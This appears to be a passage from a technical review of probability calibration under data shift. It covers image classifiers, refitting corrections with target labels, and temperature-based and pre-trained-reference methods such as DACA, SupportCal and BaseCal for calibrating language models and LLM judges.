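Some methods change the network itself. Zhang and colleagues assume that shifts mostly alter fine detail in images, but not the shapes of objects. In each pass through the training data, their frequency-aware training method removes fine detail from a random 5% of the images, much as strong JPEG compression does. This makes the network rely less on texture, but it also tends to make it underconfident on clean images.

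To prevent that, the method computes two gradients at each training step, one for the main loss and one for a smooth version of the ECE on unaltered images. If a step along the first would increase the calibration error, the method removes the part of the step responsible. Training takes 18% longer. The ECEs on shifted data were:

| Target data | Ordinary training, temperature scaling | New method, uncorrected | New method, temperature scaling |
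|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 0.172 | 0.090 | 0.099 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 0.133 | 0.085 | 0.076 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, corrupted | 0.362 | 0.124 | 0.112 |
| Office-Home, new visual style | 0.151 | 0.204 | 0.139 |

The new method's gains are large on corrupted images. On Office-Home, ordinary training with temperature scaling did better than the new method without it, and combining the two added little. Part of the gain comes from the method's main loss, dual focal loss, an existing loss that discourages overconfidence. Dual focal loss alone gave an uncorrected ECE of 0.162 on corrupted CIFAR-10 and 0.229 on Office-Home. In a test with a small Vision Transformer on tissue samples from other hospitals, it did slightly better alone (0.092) than within the new method (0.101).

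Ensembles are the older alternative. In tests by Ovadia and colleagues, they did much better than temperature scaling on corrupted ImageNet photographs. An ensemble becomes less confident where its members disagree, so it works if they disagree more on the inputs they get wrong. A developer can measure disagreement on target data without labels, but if every member has learned the same mistake, they will agree on it.

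Developers with labelled data from several hospitals or cameras can check both approaches better by leaving one hospital or camera out of the training data and measuring calibration on it. How well this predicts calibration at a new hospital or camera depends on how similar it is to the one left out.

### Labelling some target data and refitting

The plain alternative is to label a random sample of the target data and fit the correction again. Pampari and Ermon compared this with importance weighting. They fitted corrections to labels for 30% of the target data and measured the ECE on the rest. That 30% was roughly 150 to 850 labels on Office-31, a set of office objects from three sources, and 730 to 1,330 on Office-Home. They tried a single temperature and a full matrix with intercepts, which has 992 parameters for the 31 classes of Office-31 and 4,290 for the 65 of Office-Home. Averaged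 over all pairs of source and target, the ECEs were:

| Dataset | Correction | Uncorrected | Source labels | Weighted source labels | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | Temperature | 0.087 | 0.070 | 0.059 | 0.030 |
| Office-31 | Full matrix | 0.087 | 0.133 | 0.069 | 0.054 |
| Office-Home | Temperature | 0.103 | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.036 |
| Office-Home | Full matrix | 0.103 | 0.134 | 0.088 | 0.063 |

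Fitting a temperature to target labels cut the error by about half or more compared with the best label-free result. Target labels also improved the full matrix, but a temperature fitted to the same labels did better on 10 of the 12 Office-Home pairs. Pampari and Ermon mention no penalty on the matrix, and a well-chosen one would probably have narrowed the gap. The matrix fitted to source labels was worse than no correction on both datasets. This is consistent with the suspicion that flexible corrections transfer badly, although overfitting could explain it without any shift in the data.

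Refitting didn't help everywhere. For the network trained on Amazon pictures and tested on DSLR photographs, the ECE was only 0.038 before refitting, and a temperature fitted to about 150 target labels raised it to 0.047. A small error takes many labels to correct, as the section on sample size showed.

A few hundred target labels are enough to correct a large error. In the example of easy and hard inputs, the old correction was off by 22.5 percentage points. With 300 target labels, the refitted confidence would have a standard error of 2.7 points. Those labels give a slightly more precise estimate than 1,000 source labels with perfect weights, and the method doesn't depend on covariate shift. However, the labelled cases have to be a random sample. If the developer labels only the cases a doctor found doubtful, the network will look less accurate than it is.

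Fitting a full matrix takes many more labels than fitting a temperature. With d independent parameters and n labels, random error raises log-loss by about d/2n. For 10 classes and 300 labels, that is 1/600, or about 0.002, for a temperature. For the 99 independent parameters of a Dirichlet map it is about 0.17, and probably more, because the formula assumes far more labels than parameters. Keeping the matrix fitted to source data and refitting only the intercepts and one overall temperature leaves 10 independent parameters, which reduces the increase to about 0.017. Under label shift, keeping the matrix fixed does not make the correction less accurate, since only the intercepts should change.

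### Can a refitted map show what changed?

Kull and colleagues suggest refitting a Dirichlet map after a shift and using its parameters to identify what changed. With 300 labels spread evenly over 10 classes, the standard error of an intercept is at least 0.18. Doubling a class's frequency raises its intercept by 0.69, so the change would usually be detectable. The off-diagonal entries are harder to estimate, because a network that is right 70% of the time makes about 90 mistakes on 300 examples, an average of one for each ordered pair of classes.

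Comparing two fits would be more reliable than reading single entries. The developer refits only the intercepts, then refits the whole map with a penalty that keeps it close to the old one, and compares their log-loss on fresh labels. If the full refit is clearly better, something besides the class frequencies has changed.

Even a precisely fitted map can't show why accuracy has changed, because its only input is the network's output. If accuracy at 90% confidence has fallen to 68%, the refitted map will be the same whether harder patients have arrived or a new guideline has changed the diagnosis. To find out which happened, the developer can have experts relabel some old cases under the current rules. If the new labels differ from the old ones, the definition has changed.

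## Do these methods work on language models?

A single fitted temperature works well on a language model if every question has a short list of possible answers and the developer has labels for questions of the same kind. On medical exam questions, it reduced the ECE of three post-trained models by more than 80%. Free-form answers are harder to calibrate because it isn't obvious what the classes are. General-purpose assistants are also harder to calibrate because their users ask about anything, so no single validation set is representative.

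### Two uses of temperature

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax turns these logits into probabilities for drawing the next token. Users can change the temperature, which divides the logits before the softmax. They set it by hand, usually low for predictable text and high for varied text. A fitted temperature instead minimises the log-loss on labelled questions. The developer can apply it just when computing confidence, which leaves the text unchanged.

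Raising the temperature always makes the choice of a single token more uncertain, unless all the logits are equal, but it can make a whole text less uncertain. Mattei and Loureiro show this with a toy language that has two tokens, 0 and 1, and texts of length two. The first token is 1 with probability 0.51. After a 1, the second token is again 1 with probability 0.51, but after a 0 it is 1 with probability only 0.01. Applying the temperature at each step gives:

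| Temperature | Probability that the first token is 1 | Entropy of the whole text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.550 | 1.067 |
| 0.5 | 0.520 | 1.053 |
| 1 | 0.510 | 1.074 |

Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 0.5 makes the first token more likely to be 0, and after a 0 the second token is almost certain. This outweighs the small rise in uncertainty about the first token, so overall uncertainty falls. Applying the temperature to the probabilities of whole texts would avoid the problem, but it requires summing over every possible text. Mattei and Loureiro leave open how much the effect matters in real models.

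### What are the classes?

The most literal choice is to treat each possible next token as a class, which makes k the size of the vocabulary. But a token's probability is not the probability that the answer is right. A model can answer a question about the capital of France with "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, so a low probability for "It's" may only reflect uncertainty about wording.

For multiple-choice questions, developers can apply the softmax to only the logits for the letters A to D, then fit a temperature as they would for an image classifier. They can also turn a free-form answer into a two-class problem by asking the model whether its answer is correct and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

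In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measure a language model's confidence by grouping its answers by meaning. They sample 50 responses to each question at a temperature of 1, extract a short answer from each, and count how many mean the same thing. If 35 of the 50 mean "Paris", the model's confidence in "Paris" is 0.7.

A developer could fit a temperature to these shares, since the method needs only probabilities. But if all 50 answers agree, that answer's share is 1 and every other share is 0, and no temperature can change these values. The correction would therefore fail on the most confident answers unless the developer first smooths the shares.

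Changing the temperature of the text, rather than of the answers, keeps the most probable text the same but can change the most common answer, because one answer can have several wordings. Suppose "Lyon" has one likely wording, with probability 0.4, and "Paris" has six, with probability 0.1 each, so "Paris" leads by 0.6 to 0.4. A temperature of 0.5 for whole texts squares each probability before rescaling, which gives 0.16 for "Lyon" and 6 × 0.01 = 0.06 for "Paris". After rescaling, "Lyon" leads with 73%.

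Some providers don't expose token probabilities. Developers can still sample several answers, which costs more, or ask the model to state its confidence as a number and fit a temperature to that number. Stated confidence is often a poor starting point, partly because models tend to give a few round values.

### Calibration before and after post-training

Developers first pre-train a language model to predict the next token in a vast collection of text, minimising the log-loss. They then post-train it to be a useful assistant, usually by fine-tuning it on example answers and then rewarding answers that people prefer. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) recounts that, in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, the model's ECE was higher after post-training.

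Nakkiran and colleagues tested this more broadly, in over 650 combinations of model, dataset and answer style. The models ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the datasets covered trivia, factual questions and mathematics. Nearly all the pre-trained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whatever their size. Many post-trained models were poorly calibrated, typically because they were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral-7B, the version trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers was much worse calibrated than both the pre-trained version and the one fine-tuned only on example answers.

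Nakkiran and colleagues use the log-loss to explain why pre-trained models can be calibrated. If a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them, making every wording of its favoured answer slightly less probable would lower the loss. They prove that a model is confidence-calibrated over groups of answers exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss, and conjecture that pre-training removes errors that are easy to correct in this way. Training on preferences doesn't minimise the log-loss, so this argument gives no reason to expect calibration afterwards.

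This also suggests that the image classifiers of 2017 were different because their developers kept training after the test log-loss had begun to rise, whereas developers of language models stop before it does.

The conjecture requires that the distribution of the model's final answers be predictable from the question alone. Step-by-step reasoning breaks this condition because the answer often depends on how the reasoning goes. Pre-trained models that reasoned before answering mathematics questions were underconfident. On school problems, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right, but its share was well below 100%.

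Post-trained models that reasoned before answering were mostly underconfident on school problems and overconfident on harder, competition-style ones. A temperature fitted to the school problems would therefore tend to be below 1 and worsen overconfidence on the harder ones. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* also points out that Nakkiran and colleagues tested only short answers, so their results may not extend to long scientific ones.

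A single temperature corrects most of the miscalibration when the questions are similar and labelled. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, fitted temperatures on MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical exam questions. The ECE fell from 26.6% to 1.8% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, from 21.8% to 4.1% for Qwen2.5-72B, and from 19.8% to 3.6% for Llama-3-70B.

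They also compared versions of Llama-3.1-8B from successive stages of post-training. The ECE on MedMCQA was 14.9% after fine-tuning on example answers and 25.1% after preference training. It was 25.2% after a final stage of reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check.

### Predicting the temperature for a new task

A developer can label medical questions to calibrate a medical system, but a general assistant might also get questions about law or programming. Two methods from 2024 predict the temperature instead of fitting it separately for each task.

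Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*, train a small network ψ on labelled data from many tasks. Its input is φ(x), the vector that the language model computes from a prompt x just before the logits. For a new task with N unlabelled prompts, the temperature is the average output:

$$T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \psi\big(\phi(x_n)\big)$$

During training, ψ learns to produce temperatures that give a low log-loss on the labelled tasks, with a mild penalty for temperatures far from 1. Using ψ slows the language model by only about 0.5%. Shen and colleagues also found that a network trained for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2-Chat improved the calibration of the 70-billion-parameter version.

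The method assumes that prompts with similar vectors need similar temperatures, including in new tasks. It also requires prompts to be grouped by task. An assistant that receives questions from many tasks would have to sort them first or give each question its own temperature, and Shen and colleagues found per-question temperatures less accurate.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, vary the temperature within a task by predicting one for every token. They fit the predictor on an ordinary fine-tuning dataset, using the next token of the example answer as the label. They report improvements of 10% to 50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks. The method doesn't need separate labels for each task, but it assumes that a correction learned from the wording of example answers also suits the answers to new questions.

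### Using the pre-trained model as a reference

If post-training spoils calibration, the pre-trained version of the same model may show what the confidence should have been. DACA, the method that Luo, Wang and colleagues propose, runs both versions on unlabelled questions and keeps the set A of questions where they choose the same option. With p_n for the pre-trained model's probabilities and z_n for the post-trained model's logits, it finds the temperature that minimises

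$$\sum_{n \in A} \text{KL}\big(p_n \,\|\, \text{softmax}(z_n/T)\big)$$

Leaving out the questions on which the two models disagree prevents underconfidence. Suppose there are two options and the post-trained model always has a logit gap of 4 between them. On half of the questions, the pre-trained model gives the post-trained model's choice a probability of 0.7, so they agree. On the other half, it gives that choice only 0.4, so they disagree. Fitting to all the questions gives a temperature of 19.9 and a confidence of 0.55. If the post-trained model is right 70% of the time, it is then underconfident by 15 points. Fitting only to the questions on which the models agree gives a temperature of 4.72 and the correct confidence of 0.7.

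Luo and colleagues also try to prove that a disagreement makes the best temperature infinite whenever the pre-trained model gives the post-trained model's choice a probability below 1/k, where k is the number of options. This is true for two options but can fail with more. If the post-trained logits are (4, 3, −7) and the pre-trained probabilities are (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), the choice gets less than a third, but the best temperature is finite. The temperature goes to infinity only if the average logit weighted by the pre-trained probabilities, here 2.3, is no higher than the unweighted average, here 0.

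DACA relies on two assumptions instead of labels. The first is that the pre-trained model's confidence matches its accuracy on the questions where the two models agree. Good calibration over all questions doesn't guarantee this, because agreement may itself be a sign that an answer is right. The second is that the temperature fitted where the models agree also suits the questions where they disagree.

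DACA often works almost as well as using labels. For Gemma-3-12B, it reduced the average ECE over the 57 subjects of the MMLU exam from 23.7% to 8.6%, compared with 9.7% for a temperature fitted to each subject's small labelled validation set. Small test sets probably inflate all these figures. The reference model can also come from a different developer. With the pre-trained Gemma-3-12B as reference, the ECE of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, fell from 21.2% to 7.0% on MedMCQA. But for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics questions, DACA only reduced the ECE from 15.2% to 7.5%, while using labels reduced it to 3.0%.

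The disagreements that DACA discards can be a large part of the data. In *SupportCal*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), a different group, found median disagreement rates of 29% on MedMCQA and 47% on mathematics questions. Adding back about half of the disagreements improved calibration more than adding back all of them, so their method gives each disagreement a weight between 0 and 1.

The weight is the product of two ratios. If the pre-trained model gives its own favourite 0.45 and the post-trained model's choice 0.36, the first ratio is 0.36/0.45 = 0.8. The second is the same ratio averaged over one or more other pre-trained models. If that is 0.5, the question counts 0.4 times as much as an agreement. The average ECEs were:

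| Questions | Models | Uncorrected | DACA | SupportCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 12 | 31.9% | 6.7% | 5.1% |
| Mathematics | 7 | 26.4% | 7.8% | 5.7% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 6 | not reported | 16.6% | 15.1% |

These methods depend heavily on the task, as the high error on tweets shows. On mathematics, a simpler label-free method that averages a model's predictions over different orders of the options also did better than *SupportCal* for three of the seven models. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also criticises DACA for discarding disagreements, and its method aligns the models' internal processing as well as their final confidence.

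For free-form answers, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, don't fit a temperature at all. They pass the post-trained model's answer to the pre-trained model and use the average probability it gives to the answer's tokens as the confidence. A cheaper version predicts the pre-trained model's internal vectors from those of the post-trained one. The table shows ECEs for Llama-3.1-8B with the full version:

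| Dataset | Uncorrected | Pre-trained model's confidence | Temperature fitted to labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.023 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.107 | 0.038 | 0.031 |
| WebQuestions | 0.383 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.246 | 0.046 |
| SQuAD | 0.526 | 0.296 | 0.091 |

Using the pre-trained model worked nearly as well as using labels on the first two datasets, where the uncorrected error was smallest, but much worse on the others. But for Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU, the temperature fitted with labels only lowered the ECE from 0.257 to 0.226, while DACA lowered it to 0.070. DACA also adjusts a single temperature, so the labelled temperature was probably poorly fitted.

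### Moving a correction between tasks

Developers increasingly use language models as judges to grade other models' answers. Afrin and Shihab tested whether a correction fitted to a judge on one task still works on another. Their eight tasks included school mathematics, reading comprehension, summarising and programming. Two small models generated the answers, and each judge wrote a number between 0 and 1 for the probability that an answer was correct.

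The main test used eight open judges with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each pair of tasks, Afrin and Shihab fitted corrections to 24 labelled answers from the first task and measured the Brier score on 24 from the second. Eight judges and 56 ordered pairs of tasks give 448 transfers. For comparison, they also fitted corrections to 16 other labelled answers from the second task:

| Correction | Average change in Brier score | Transfers it made worse |
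|---|---|---|
| Temperature, source labels | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt scaling, source labels | −0.052 | 34% |
| Beta calibration, source labels | −0.046 | 34% |
| Platt scaling, weighted source labels | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt scaling, adjusted for label shift | +0.023 | 49% |
| Temperature, labels from the seven other tasks | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature, 16 target labels | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt scaling, 16 target labels | −0.136 | 12% |

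A temperature fitted to sixteen labels from the target task did better than anything else, at 9%. The fairer comparison is with the 13% for a temperature fitted to source labels, though the paper's abstract compares that result with the 34% for Platt scaling fitted to source labels.

Beta calibration is Dirichlet calibration with two classes, so these results are direct evidence on how Dirichlet calibration transfers, which the image experiments didn't provide. Beta calibration made about a third of the transfers worse. With only 24 labels for three parameters, overfitting probably accounts for some of that. The intercept is another likely cause, because it carries over the source task's share of correct answers. In a fifth of the Platt fits, the slope fell almost to zero, so the map gave nearly every answer the same probability.

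The benefits of temperature scaling are less impressive than they look because the judges were so poor to begin with. The source-fitted temperature lowered their average Brier score from 0.414 to 0.267, but always answering 0.5 gives a better score, 0.25, on the version used here. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from moving extreme confidences towards 0.5.

Better judges had less room to improve. Four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters started at 0.299, and Platt scaling fitted on source data made 55% of their transfers worse. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only frontier model in the test, the same method raised the Brier score by 0.052 on average. Platt scaling with 16 target labels lowered it by 0.052 and made no transfer worse.

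Afrin and Shihab also checked why the label-free corrections failed. Importance weighting lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256 under a simulated covariate shift. It failed on the real tasks because the source and target questions overlapped too little, and a classifier could tell them apart almost perfectly. Adjusting for label shift helped when only the share of correct answers changed, but it didn't help on the real tasks, where other things had changed too.

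The difference in accuracy between two tasks did not reliably predict harmful transfers either. Its correlation with the effect of Platt scaling was 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero, and only 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. A formal test based on this difference detected only 13% of harmful transfers, even with 1,024 target labels.

Better probabilities can also lead to worse decisions if a system keeps its old threshold. In one simulation, the system accepted a judge's grade if the confidence was at least 0.5. Platt scaling fitted to other tasks cut the share of accepted grades from 74% to 37% and raised the average loss from its decisions from 0.507 to 0.728.

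These results are based on only 40 answers per task, all in English, and the labels for two of the eight tasks are approximate. The results for individual transfers are therefore noisy, and the averages are more reliable.

### Where could Dirichlet calibration be used?

Dirichlet calibration isn't practical for next-token prediction. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the map would have about 10 billion parameters, more than many of the language models in these experiments. Shen and colleagues say they calibrate only the top answer's confidence because of the vocabulary's size.

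Grouping answers by meaning creates a different problem for Dirichlet calibration, because the groups change from question to question. They might be "Paris" and "Lyon" for one question and "1809" and "1812" for the next, so a row of the matrix would have no fixed meaning. Temperature scaling can be applied to any list of groups, however long.

For multiple-choice questions with four options, Dirichlet calibration has only 20 parameters, which a few thousand labels are enough to fit. But the letters A to D stand for different answers in different questions. The method could therefore correct a model's tendency to choose A too often, but it couldn't learn that the model confuses two diseases. It is better suited to tasks with fixed categories, such as sorting tweets into negative, neutral and positive.

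Luo, Wang and colleagues tested its close relative, matrix scaling, on MedMCQA. The ECEs for Qwen2.5-72B, which started at about 21.8%, were:

| Correction | DACA, no labels | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 3.9% | 4.1% |
| Vector scaling | 4.1% | 4.6% |
| Matrix scaling | 4.4% | 4.2% |

The extra parameters brought no improvement, as one would expect if the model has no strong preference for particular letters. ECE also uses only the probability of the chosen option, so it could miss improvements in the probabilities of the other three.
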